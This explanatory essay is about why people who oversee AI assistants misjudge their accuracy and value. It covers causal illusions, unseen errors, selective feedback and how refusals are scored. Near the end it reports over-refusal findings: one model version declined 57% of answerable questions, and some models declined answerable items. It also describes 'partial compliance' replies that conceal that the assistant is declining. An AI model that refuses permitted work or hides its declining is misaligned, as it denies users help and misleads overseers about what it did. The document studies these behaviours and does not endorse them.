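People prefer using a remedy even without prompting. In *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information*, Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2015) gave 64 students the same free choice with 40 patients. The students used a worthless drug on 72% of the patients and rated it 54. They gave a rating of 70 to another drug, which raised the recovery rate from 12.5% to 75%, so they could tell the two apart but still overrated the worthless one.

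Psychologists once explained such results by personal involvement, on the theory that people like to credit their own actions. *Illusions of causality*, a review of this research, points out that people may instead just act often and so see more coincidences. One of the few experiments to test the involvement theory did find a stronger illusion when the possible cause was the participant's own behaviour, but its report doesn't include how often those participants acted, so frequent action may explain that result too.

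It is reasonable to use the drug on most patients if the aim is to cure them. The lawyer uses the assistant because she wants to write good letters and go home, and writing some of them alone to create a control group would seem perverse. But this leaves her knowing less about whether the assistant helps. If she has written 20 letters unaided, one letter turning out differently changes her unaided success rate by 5 percentage points. With 5 unaided letters, it changes the rate by 20 points, and with none she has no rate to compare.

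Even a decent number of unaided letters can mislead her if she chooses which ones to write alone. Suppose easy letters succeed 90% of the time and hard ones 50%, with or without the assistant. She uses it for 60 easy letters and 20 hard ones, and writes 10 of each alone. The aided letters succeed 80% of the time (54 + 10 out of 80) and the unaided ones 70% (9 + 5 out of 20). Delta P is 0.10, although the assistant made no difference. If she saved it for hard letters instead, the comparison could hide a real benefit. The safest way to avoid this is to choose at random which letters she writes alone.

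### Does experience cure it?

The Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard theory of learning, predicts that the illusion fades with experience. In this model, the mind strengthens the link between drug and recovery too fast at first, then corrects it as cases accumulate.

Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019), in *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, tested this with 150 students. Half rated Batatrim after 48 patients and the other half after 288. In both conditions, 75% of the patients took it and 75% recovered. The ratings were about the same, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no difference. On this evidence, another year of letters would not correct the lawyer's opinion of her assistant.

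Asking students repeatedly helped somewhat, though they still gave the drug a high rating when it had no effect. The students who gave a rating after 48 patients answered the same questions after every further 48. By the end they rated the drug 43.8 on average, while those who answered only once, after all 288, rated it 55.3. Each time, the students also estimated how many of 100 new patients would recover with the drug and how many without it. Their estimates for treated patients stayed level, but those for untreated patients rose, so the repeated questions may have drawn attention to cases they had been neglecting.

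These averages hide differences between people. García-Arch, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2024), in *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions*, grouped people by how their ratings changed over repeated questioning. In a representative UK sample of 300, 77% kept a steady illusion across three rounds of 48 patients, while 23% started with a weaker one that weakened further. The two groups gave similar estimates of how many patients would recover with the drug, but the people who kept the illusion guessed about 19 percentage points lower for patients who took nothing.

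In a fourth round, participants could choose whom to treat. People with a persistent illusion gave the drug to 71% of patients, compared with 40% for people who had been correcting theirs. Overseers with a persistent illusion about an assistant may therefore be less inclined to collect the unaided cases they need to correct it.

Paranormal belief also goes with stronger illusions. In the experiment by Blanco and colleagues, students with more of these beliefs rated the worthless drug higher (a correlation of 0.28), which the researchers attribute to their using it more often. The beliefs had no such link with ratings of the drug that worked.

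The other trait is a tendency to jump to conclusions. Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute (2021), in *The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality*, measured it with a game in which people draw coloured beads from a box until they feel ready to say which of two mixtures it holds. The fewer beads people drew, the higher they rated a useless drug, with correlations of −0.28 among 100 online participants and −0.33 among 61 students. Differences in how many patients people looked at did not account for this link, which fits the finding that seeing 288 cases helps no more than seeing 48.

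The evidence so far suggests that what people do with cases matters more than how many they see. Teaching them to look for comparison cases also helps. After the training described in *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, teenagers had a weaker causal illusion, partly because they used the drug less.

### What AI users believe about their own results

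None of these participants used an AI assistant. Studies of people who used one have mostly measured something else, such as how well those people think they performed.

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024, published in a journal in 2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone had to consult ChatGPT, then running the since-superseded GPT-4o, at least once per problem. Afterwards they estimated their score and what they and ChatGPT would each have scored alone. The last row below is the first row minus the second.

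| | What participants believed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Score with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Score without it | 11.6 | 9.5, in an earlier sample of 3,543 people |
| ChatGPT's score alone | 17.7 | 13.7, averaged over 100 runs |
| Gain from using ChatGPT | 4.9 | 3.5 |

The study covers people's beliefs about themselves and about the AI, and both were too favorable. ChatGPT did help, so the study doesn't show a causal illusion. People may have overestimated the gain by about 1.4 points, but that figure is uncertain because the unaided scores came from different people at a different time. They overestimated their aided scores by 3.5 points, but most of that error would apparently have been there without ChatGPT, because they also overestimated their unaided scores by about 2 points. A second study of 452 people, which had its own unaided group and paid participants for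 accurate self-assessment, also found better scores and inflated estimates.

The participants could barely tell their right answers from their wrong ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. They got about 7 of the 20 problems wrong but believed they had got only 3 or 4 wrong, so in effect they counted about half of their wrong answers as confirmed successes. An overseer who makes this mistake will fill in the table wrongly even if she has plenty of unaided work for comparison.

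Most of the users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, according to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from the Finnish research institute HIIT. Many pasted in the problem and accepted the answer. People with more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, though the correlation was only 0.21.

Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of this and related work, suggests that AI improves what people produce faster than it improves their ability to judge it, and that people then judge themselves by what they produced. This is plausible, but it doesn't always happen. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants predicted how many questions they would get right on a short final test. Those who had worked with an AI assistant and no other help underestimated their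 score by 0.53 questions on average, and those who had worked without AI by 0.93. The differences among the experiment's five groups were small enough to be due to chance. This experiment also measured people's beliefs about themselves, and it found no sign that using AI automatically makes them overrate their performance.

Time saved is harder to judge than a test score, because nobody can see how long the same job would have taken without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed they had cut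 it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

This looks much more like a causal illusion, since the programmers credited the tools with a benefit they didn't provide. But the mechanism must be at least partly different, because roughly half of their tasks were unaided, which gave them plenty of comparison cases, and they still got the direction of the effect wrong. They may have misjudged how long tasks took, perhaps because waiting for an AI tool feels less like work than typing does. If so, an overseer who wants to know whether an assistant saves time needs to measure how long tasks take, both with the assistant and without it.

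The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. METR started a larger trial that August and reported on it in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for programmers from the original trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both margins of error included no effect. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had the same problem as the lawyer, because people who like a tool stop supplying the unaided work that would show how much it helps.

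Unaided work also doesn't help much as a comparison if people can't remember which work they did unaided. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) had 184 people come up with ideas and write them out, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, people remembered less accurately where their work had come from if they had used AI. They did worst when they had mixed the two, for instance by having an idea themselves and writing it out with the chatbot. The experiment didn't measure what people believed about the AI, themselves or time saved, and it doesn't show a causal illusion.

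Random mix-ups of this kind would make a real benefit look smaller rather than create a false one. Suppose 72 of the lawyer's 80 aided letters succeed (90%), but only 12 of her 20 unaided ones do (60%). If she misremembers whether she used the assistant for a quarter of each kind, she will recall 65 letters as aided, of which 57 succeeded, and 35 as unaided, of which 27 succeeded. The success rates she remembers are then 88% and 77%, so a real advantage of 30 percentage points shrinks to about 11.

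## Which errors the overseer never sees

In practice, the lawyer never learns of many of the assistant's errors. She knew how each piece of work turned out in the examples so far, even if she weighed it badly or forgot it later. When errors go unseen, her record of the assistant's work is too favourable, even if she remembers every outcome she saw and weighs them all correctly.

Suppose she also asks a chat assistant 100 legal research questions over a few months. She checks some of the answers against the statutes and uses the rest without checking. If nothing goes wrong the week she uses an unchecked answer, she will probably remember it as a good one, although she knows only that nobody has complained.

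The overseer is even less likely to check for what the assistant failed to mention. An answer gives her something to check, such as a case name or a date, but a contract the assistant didn't flag or a risk it left out of a memo doesn't. To find the omission, she would have to redo the work she was hoping to avoid.

Other errors surface late, or only to someone other than the overseer. A missing liability cap does no harm until there is a dispute. Suppose a missed fault is equally likely to come to light at any time in the three years after signing. After six months of steady use, the average contract is three months old, so only about one in twelve missed faults will have surfaced, which is one or two of the contract assistant's 16. The client may take even those disputes to another firm, in which case the lawyer won't hear of them. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance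 Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives college admissions, long-term investment and matchmaking as other work where results can take a long time to arrive.

Finally, some wrong answers pass inspection. The lawyer checks an answer and misses the error. This distorts her record more than an unchecked answer does, because she now counts the wrong answer as a confirmed success.

### How accurate the assistant appears

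A short formula gives the size of the distortion. Let p be the assistant's true accuracy, k the share of answers the lawyer checks, chosen at random, and d the chance that a check catches an error. The share of answers that are wrong is 1 − p. A wrong answer counts against the assistant only if she checks it and the check works, so the share she knows to be wrong is (1 − p) × k × d. If she treats everything else as right, then

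apparent accuracy = 1 − (1 − p)kd

Suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time, the overseer checks 30% of its answers, and a check catches half of the errors. Of 100 answers, 20 are wrong. She checks 6 of those and catches 3, so the assistant appears 97% accurate. She records the other 17 wrong answers as successes, 14 because she never checked them and 3 because she missed the error when she did.

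With the same checking habits, much better and much worse assistants look nearly alike:

| True accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 | Errors she catches | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.75 | 99.25% |
| 80% | 20 | 3 | 97% |
| 50% | 50 | 7.5 | 92.5% |

She catches only 15% of the errors (0.3 × 0.5), so any difference in accuracy between two assistants looks to her only 15% as large as it is. If an update made the 80% accurate assistant wrong half the time, she would see its accuracy fall by less than five points. If she is pleased with the apparent 97% accuracy and cuts her checks from 30% to 10%, the assistant will appear 99% accurate without having improved.

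She could get a better estimate by counting only the answers she checked. Of those 30, 27 would look right, or 90%. That removes the effect of unchecked work but not of weak checks, and she would still get 90% if she checked all 100. To reach the true figure, she has to know what share of errors her checks miss. If they catch half, the 10% she found wrong means about 20% are wrong.

The formula assumes that no errors reach her by another route, such as a client's complaint, and that she never rejects a right answer. Either assumption can be wrong, and the assistant then looks worse. If she wrongly rejected 5% of the right answers she checked, its apparent accuracy would drop to about 96%. Some people reject far more than that. *The Decision to Verify*, a 2026 study of how people use chat assistants for information, cites earlier work in which some users hesitated to accept a model's predictions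 even when the model was substantially more accurate than people. It treats this reluctance as a neglected problem that can do as much harm as accepting too much. Errors needn't all be equally easy to catch, since d can be an average, but if they vary, the errors left in her record will mostly be the subtle ones.

The assumption most likely to fail is that she checks at random. If she doesn't, the formula still works as long as k means the share of *wrong* answers she checks. Suppose she is good at picking out suspicious answers, and her 30 checks include 12 of the 20 wrong ones. She catches 6, and the assistant appears 94% accurate. But if the wrong answers read more smoothly than the right ones, her 30 checks might include only 3 wrong ones. She would then catch one or two, and the assistant would appear about 98.5% accurate.

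Counting only the checked answers no longer helps much either. It gives 80% in the first case, which is correct only by luck, and 95% in the second. To tell which case she is in, she has to check some answers she had no reason to doubt, which is the argument for random audits.

### How experience can sustain unfounded confidence

Psychologists studied this problem long before there were AI assistants. In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people remained very confident in their judgment even though research had found that experts and non-experts alike often judge poorly, and that some clinical predictions had no validity at all. They looked for the explanation in the feedback people get after acting on a judgment.

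Suppose the lawyer's firm has an AI assistant choose its trainees. There are 100 applicants, 70 of whom would do well, and the assistant picks 30 effectively at random. On average, 21 of the 30 will do well. The partners see more than twice as many successes as failures and conclude that the assistant is a decent judge of people.

The firm sees only how the applicants it hired performed, and 70% of them did well. Of the 70 it turned away, 49 would have done well, which is also 70%, so delta P, the difference between the two rates, is zero. The firm's successes came from the base rate of good applicants.

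Acting on a judgment can also change the outcome. The firm trains and mentors the people it hires, and if this raises their chance of doing well from 70% to 80%, 24 of the 30 will succeed instead of 21. The partners may credit the assistant with the three extra successes, which the mentoring produced. Likewise, if the assistant flags a renewal clause in a contract and the lawyer rewrites it, nobody will dispute the original clause. She may take this as proof that the flag was right, but there would also be no dispute if it was a false alarm.

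More experience of this kind doesn't correct the partners' belief. After ten years they would have 300 hires and around 240 successes, and still no rejected applicants to compare them with. Einhorn and Hogarth's model of confidence includes the importance of positive and negative feedback as well as its frequency, so a serious failure can count differently from a trivial success, but only if the partners hear about it.

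They could look for the missing cases, for instance by finding out how some rejected applicants did elsewhere, but people seldom do this unprompted. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in a later review of decision research, compare this neglect to a picture in which confirming evidence is the figure and possible disconfirming evidence is the background.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

People who never learn an outcome may still form a belief about it. *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007) tested what people assume in such cases. The experiment, which did not involve AI, used selective feedback, meaning that people learn the true outcome for only some cases, and those cases are not chosen at random. The 64 participants read four facts about each company in a series, such as its number of staff, and picked the companies they expected to make a profit. Half of the companies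 were profitable.

In *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning*, Ghaffarzadegan describes two groups who practised picking profitable companies. One group practised on 120 companies and learned every result. The other practised on 240 but learned the results only for companies they had picked. Both then judged 60 more without feedback. The full-feedback group picked 52% of the companies, close to the true share of profitable ones, while the selective-feedback group picked only 33%.

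Elwin and colleagues' explanation is that participants filled in the missing results from their own expectations. Someone who passed over a company expected it to lose money and, with no result to contradict this, remembered it as having lost money. A model built on this idea predicted that the selective group would pick 34%.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated how such a habit would develop. The simulated person sets a threshold for how promising a company must look and adjusts it after each mistake. With full feedback, bad picks raise the threshold and wrongly rejected companies lower it, so it settles near the best level. If the person assumes that every rejection with an unseen outcome was correct, nothing lowers the threshold, and it keeps rising until bad picks become rare.

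The simulation matched the participants' behaviour only when the simulated person counted most unseen rejections as correct. In one version that matched, the person assumed that 10% of the rejections were mistakes. With that version's settings and a selection rate of 33%, about 43% of the rejections would actually be mistakes.

These participants were judging their own decisions, not an assistant's, so applying the result to the lawyer is an inference. But an unflagged contract is much like a rejected company, because leaving it alone also prevents her from learning whether that was right. If she assumes the assistant was right about all 170 unflagged contracts, she will estimate its accuracy at 97% instead of 89%. She will believe it caught every faulty contract, when it caught 60% of them. She will also think that only 12% of her contracts are faulty (24 of 200) instead of 20%.

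*Constructivist Coding* also found that selective feedback did not impair performance, contrary to a common worry. Filling in a missing result with the most likely one is often reasonable. The lawyer would be right about 154 of the 170 missing results, but the other 16 are the ones that could harm her client.

Elwin's *Living and Learning* (2012) suggests that a person's aims affect whether a false belief survives. Participants chose job applicants and learned how well an applicant did only if they hired that person. Some began with false beliefs about what made a good applicant. When their task was to perform well, they hired fewer people, and the results seemed to confirm what they already believed. When their task was to learn, they hired more, saw a more representative sample, and revised their beliefs. A lawyer who is trying to finish her work is like the participants who were trying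 to perform well. To learn how reliable the assistant is, she would have to take time to check some of the contracts it had passed as sound.

People can also make a different mistake and ignore the missing cases. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke ran experiments on how people form beliefs when a source chooses which information to pass on. A substantial fraction of participants considered only the information they saw and used its average as an estimate for everything. For the research assistant, leaving out the unchecked answers gives an estimate of 90% when the checks are random, while counting them as right gives 97%. Leaving them out does less harm here, but the lawyer's estimate then depends entirely on which answers she happened to check.

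### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

An overseer who doesn't see outcomes can still judge the assistant by whether it agrees with her. Its answers seem right when they match hers and wrong when they contradict something she is sure of. This can work. Suppose she is right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and her mistakes are independent of the assistant's. She will agree with an assistant that is 80% accurate on 74% of the questions (0.8 × 0.9 when both are right, plus 0.2 × 0.1 when both are wrong), and with one that is 60% accurate on 58%. These agreement rates are six and two points below the assistants' accuracy, but they still rank the two correctly.

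It fails when she and the assistant make the same mistakes. Lu and Yin studied this possibility with a simple prediction model rather than a language model. They asked 301 online workers to predict whether people at real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. Participants made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their own, but they never learned whether any prediction was right.

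For the first 20 cases, Lu and Yin chose ones on which people in a pilot study had been confident and had mostly agreed with each other, though most of them had been wrong on 6 of the 20. Each participant worked with one of three models. All three were right on 14 cases, but they agreed with the usual human answer to different degrees:

| | High-agreement model | Medium-agreement model | Low-agreement model |
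|---|---|---|---|
| Model and most people both right | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Model and most people both wrong | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Only the model right | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Only most people right | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement | 100% | 70% | 40% |

Each of the three models made 6 errors, but someone who shared the usual answers and treated every disagreement as the model's mistake would count none for the first model, 6 for the second and 12 for the third.

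Ten harder cases followed, on which all three models gave identical predictions. People who had worked with the high-agreement model dropped their own answer for the model's more often than those who had worked with the low-agreement one, by about half a standard deviation. They also considered their model more accurate, competent and reliable, and they followed it more even when it was wrong. Yet on the first 20 cases the high-agreement model could not have corrected people's mistakes, because it repeated them, while the low-agreement model was right on all six cases that most people got wrong.

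In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. With this information, people relied more on the 80% model, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a significant effect. Lu and Yin suggest that a model that often disagrees with people but turns out to be accurate may make them doubt themselves. They also warn that people who rely only on an overall figure may ignore useful information in where they and the model disagree.

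In a third experiment, again without feedback, people relied less on the model when they disagreed with it on cases they felt sure about, but only if their agreements with it were also on cases they felt sure about. If the agreements were on cases they found hard, confident disagreements didn't reduce reliance. So people don't simply count agreements, and they may use the cases they are sure of to look for obvious mistakes.

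Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller effect of earlier agreement in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*. Their 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years, with help from real statistical models. In the first 15 cases, the researchers made the model agree with each participant on 9, 5 or 1 of the ten hard cases. Half of the participants also learned the true outcomes. In the next 15 cases, earlier agreement barely changed how often participants' answers matched the model's. The middle level of agreement raised some measures of reliance compared with the lowest, but only among participants who had not learned the outcomes. The highest level had no clear further effect.

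The two studies can be reconciled because Lu and Yin varied agreement on cases people felt sure about, while Fogliato and colleagues varied it on hard ones, where participants were right only 45% of the time. If a person is right half the time on yes-or-no questions and her mistakes are independent of the model's, she will agree with the model half the time, however accurate it is. Agreement on such cases is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, and people who ignored it were sensible. Fogliato and colleagues also told everyone that the model was well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities matched how often the events occurred, so participants had less need to use agreement as a stand-in for accuracy.

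Agreement with the model affected people's confidence in their own ability. Among those who saw no outcomes, confidence was 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale at the middle level of agreement than at the lowest. Among those who saw outcomes, agreement had no detectable effect on confidence. Seeing outcomes also lowered reliance on the model. In the low-agreement group, people's answers matched the model's on 66% of the later cases if they had seen outcomes and on 76% if they hadn't. The model was only about 66% accurate on test data, and people who saw outcomes could see its errors.

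Agreement with the assistant is most useful to the lawyer in her own specialty, provided that they don't share misconceptions. They might, since a language model is trained on the same textbooks and articles that lawyers read. She learns little from agreement outside her specialty, although she has more reason to ask for help there.

### Wrong answers that pass inspection

The worked example assumed that a check catches half of the errors, which is roughly what the LSAT experiment by Fernandes and colleagues implies. The figure will vary with the task and with how hard someone looks. A lawyer can find out in a minute whether a cited case exists, but she may need an hour to find out whether it supports the argument.

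Some answers are hard to check even for someone who tries. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes a "source barrier" that arises when a model answers without looking up documents, which leaves the user no source to compare the answer with. Models that cite sources remove part of the barrier, but they also select and summarise the material and may misrepresent it, so confirming that a source exists does not confirm that it supports the answer.

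People may also look less closely at the wrong answers than at the right ones. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants answered questions with help from an assistant called Theta. This is how they behaved when Theta was right and when it was wrong:

| | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
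| Average confidence rating for their own answer | 4.82 | 5.10 |
| Asked a follow-up question | 34% | 29% |
| Time per question | 71 seconds | 63 seconds |

The differences are small, but all three go in the wrong direction. The researchers suggest that participants' intuitions about those questions may have been wrong. If so, Theta made mistakes that people were already inclined to make, as the high-agreement model did in Lu and Yin's experiment. In the formula, this would lower both the share of wrong answers that people check and the chance that a check succeeds.

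People may also skip checking an answer because it seems plausible. *The Decision to Verify* describes a study in which people with access to AI did significantly less fact-checking when they answered medical questions, and did worse. In another study, by Mayerhofer and colleagues (2025), people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several considered the chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". But wrong answers can also make sense, so people who judge answers this way notice only the implausible errors.

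Omissions are even harder to catch, because every line the overseer inspects may be correct. Einhorn and Hogarth's 1981 review describes an experiment without AI in which car mechanics and novices used a checklist to diagnose car trouble. The list looked so complete that both groups overlooked the possibility that it left out some causes. Similarly, a lawyer reading a memo that lists eight risks could miss a ninth that she would have thought of if she had started with a blank page.

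What people do before and after reading an answer seems to affect whether they catch its errors. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted plausible false statements in a language model's answers and recorded participants' mouse and keyboard activity. People who accepted few of the false statements tended to read the task carefully at the start, verify the model's response, and then work more independently. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which summarises the study, reports that the 77 participants solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. Those who accepted more of the false statements tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip the initial reading, and some accepted false statements even after hesitating over them. These are correlations, so the careful readers may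 have just been better at the tasks.

General warnings may not help much either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also describes a randomised trial of warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The warnings did not tell people which answers were wrong. They reduced people's trust in AI as a source of information, but did not reduce the influence of specific false statements on their reasoning.

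## How refusals and silence are credited

An overseer also fails to notice many of an assistant's correct decisions. When the contract assistant correctly leaves a sound contract unflagged, the lawyer files it and nothing happens. When a chat assistant rightly tells her it doesn't know the answer to a research question, she notices mainly that she still has no answer. She therefore probably undercounts correct refusals, which people already give the least weight of the four outcomes.

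A user often can't tell whether a refusal was correct, because that can depend on what the assistant would otherwise have said. Suppose she asks for the deadline for filing a claim and the assistant says it isn't sure. She sees the same reply whether its best guess was right or wrong. If the guess was a year off, the refusal saved her from a serious mistake, but if it was right, the refusal wasted twenty minutes of her time.

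The test of correctness also depends on why the assistant held back:

| | Correct if | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A monitoring tool stays silent | There was nothing to report | Inspect the unflagged item |
| An assistant says it doesn't know | The question has no good answer, or the assistant's answer would have been wrong | Make it answer anyway and check the answer |
| An assistant refuses on safety grounds | Answering would have done more harm than good | Judge the likely harm, which depends on who is asking and why |

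Madhusudhan and colleagues count every refusal of an answerable question as a miss. That is a reasonable way to test a model, but a lawyer who asks for a deadline is still better off with no answer than with a wrong one. Safety refusals need a separate test because a model can be right to withhold an accurate answer. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) points out that these refusals involve an ethical judgment as well as a technical limit.

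An assistant doesn't deserve credit just for declining to answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a factual test on which one version of Llama 3.1, an older Meta model, had the lowest rate of false answers among the questions it attempted, but also declined 57% of the questions that had an answer.

### Counting every silence, or none

A tool can pass or fail depending on how much credit it gets for silence. US air traffic controllers use a program called Conflict Probe, which warns them when two aircraft are likely to come too close within the next 20 minutes. It is conventional automation, not an AI assistant. In 2012 the Federal Aviation Administration wanted to put these warnings on the controllers' radar display, but controllers generally believed that the program gave too many false alarms.

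In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) examined whether Conflict Probe was accurate enough to help. They pooled 34 comparisons from 12 earlier experiments on imperfect automation and estimated that a tool has to be right at least 65% of the time before people do better with it than without it. They then scored Conflict Probe on recorded traffic. With the best settings tested, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, well above that threshold, if they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly ignored. If they left those pairs out, it was right only 19% to 33% of the time, far below the threshold.

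The gap is so large because most of the ignored pairs were never close to a conflict. In the Washington data, a conflict meant that two aircraft came within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, but the analysis included every pair that came within 25 miles and 4,000 feet. Controllers would not worry about two aircraft 24 miles apart, so the program's silence about them is correct but useless. Rein and colleagues conclude that a response should raise an accuracy score only to the extent that it informs the controller. By that standard, leaving out every correct silence is too harsh, because a controller learns something from silence about a pair 6 miles apart. They wanted controllers to help decide which correct silences should count.

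The 65% criterion is uncertain. Its margin of error runs from 39% to 72%, and only two of the 12 experiments, both from the same research group, found that automation made people do worse. The experiments also differed in what they counted. Some reported no correct refusals, while in others correct refusals made up as much as 95% of the events.

The lawyer's 200 contracts show how both extremes mislead. The table compares her assistant with a tool that never flags anything. For the last row, suppose 100 of the 160 sound contracts are standard forms that nobody would have thought to read, and her assistant flagged none of them.

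| Correct silences counted | Lawyer's assistant | Tool that never flags |
|---|---|---|
| All | 178 of 200, or 89% | 160 of 200, or 80% |
| None | 24 of 46, or 52% | 0 of 40, or 0% |
| Only those about contracts worth reading | 78 of 100, or 78% | 60 of 100, or 60% |

The useless tool easily passes a 65% criterion when every silence is counted. If the 40 faulty contracts were among 2,000, it would be 98% accurate. When no silences are counted, the useless tool rightly scores zero, but so strict a rule also fails the lawyer's assistant, which catches most of the faults and is usually right when it flags one. The last row is the fairest of the three, but 60% is still too high for a tool that does nothing.

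A simple correction is to subtract the score of the tool that never flags. The lawyer's assistant gets 18 more contracts right than that tool (24 hits minus 6 false alarms). The difference is 18 whether or not the standard forms are in the pile, because both tools get all of those right. This correction treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so the lawyer would still have to weigh them herself.

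Tests of chat assistants can go wrong in the same way. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a reply as accurate if it is either a correct answer or a correct refusal. In one of its tests, the model should decline all 100 questions, so the score is the share it declines. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would get 100%. The paper also ran a 50-question test that included answerable questions. On that test, two of the three models were too cautious and declined 10% of the questions they should have answered.

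### How people rate a refusal

People who use chat assistants tend to dislike refusals, even when the alternative is a wrong answer. In an experiment by Nahar and colleagues, 599 people in the United States each read 18 general-knowledge questions with an AI system's replies. Half of the answers were right and half were plausible falsehoods. Most participants also saw the system say it was unable to answer, either two or four times. They rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale, and right answers scored highest and refusals lowest. Right and wrong answers together averaged nearly two points more than refusals, while right answers averaged only about three quarters of a point more than wrong ones. Participants also rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones, so being fooled doesn't fully explain why they preferred wrong answers to refusals.

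Participants had some reason to be dissatisfied with refusals, since every question had a good answer. But they had nothing at stake, and a lawyer who might file a claim a year late because of a false answer could well prefer a refusal.

Participants rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. They were right in this experiment, because half of the answers were false however often the system refused. An assistant that declines when it is likely to be wrong would deserve more trust when it does answer, but the experiment does not show whether people would learn to trust it more.

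When two of the 18 replies were refusals, a short explanation, such as that the system had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, an explanation made no clear difference. Across all participants, refusals had no clear effect on the overall rating of the system. But people who strongly dislike uncertainty gave better overall ratings to the system that never refused, and they were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

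An older experiment also found that declining to answer did little harm to a system's reputation, and that answering wrongly did no more harm than declining. In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) asked 108 people to decide whether phrases from shoppers described a laptop or a jacket. Software suggested the right label for the 20 clear phrases. For the 10 ambiguous ones ("quality is most important to me no matter what brand"), it gave the right label, no label or the wrong label, depending on the group.

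| Software's suggestion on ambiguous phrases | Participants' accuracy on them | Competence rating (out of 7) | Trustworthiness rating (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 76% | 5.75 | 5.78 |
| No label | 69% | 5.58 | 5.72 |
| Wrong label | 42% | 5.75 | 5.88 |

Wrong labels lowered people's accuracy by 27 percentage points compared with no label, yet the ratings are practically the same. People could hardly tell which ambiguous labels were wrong, so they had no reason to blame the software for them or to credit it for giving no label. More than half of those who saw wrong labels said the software hadn't influenced them.

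Ratings are an even worse guide to whether a safety refusal was correct. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people play users with either a harmless or a harmful motive for the same request. One request was for classic jokes, either for a coffee-table book or to rework into something offensive. Participants liked full answers best whatever their assigned motive, and disliked refusals more when they were playing someone with bad intentions, even though those were the correct refusals.

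The type of refusal users disliked least was "partial compliance", a deliberately vague reply that gives general information without saying that the assistant is declining. It had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal. But it would make refusals harder for an overseer to count, because she would probably record such a reply as a poor answer, or even a good one.

Some users react to a refusal by leaving. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured this in logs of real conversations with 15 models, most of them now old. A model's replies are partly random, so it sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after each, using only requests that an automated filter had rated as at least slightly risky. Of the 13 combinations of model and dataset that gave precise estimates, seven showed that users were 3 to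 17 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, and six showed no clear effect. Some users who continue do so only to retry the request. Those who leave are unlikely to find out later that the refusal was justified.

### When the assistant hedges

An assistant can also give an answer and say that it is unsure. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people hard medical questions, most of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but…", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but…" had a weaker effect that could be due to chance.

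Small differences in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those with "I'm quite sure it's". A hedge therefore affects reliance much more directly than a refusal affects trust in the next answer.

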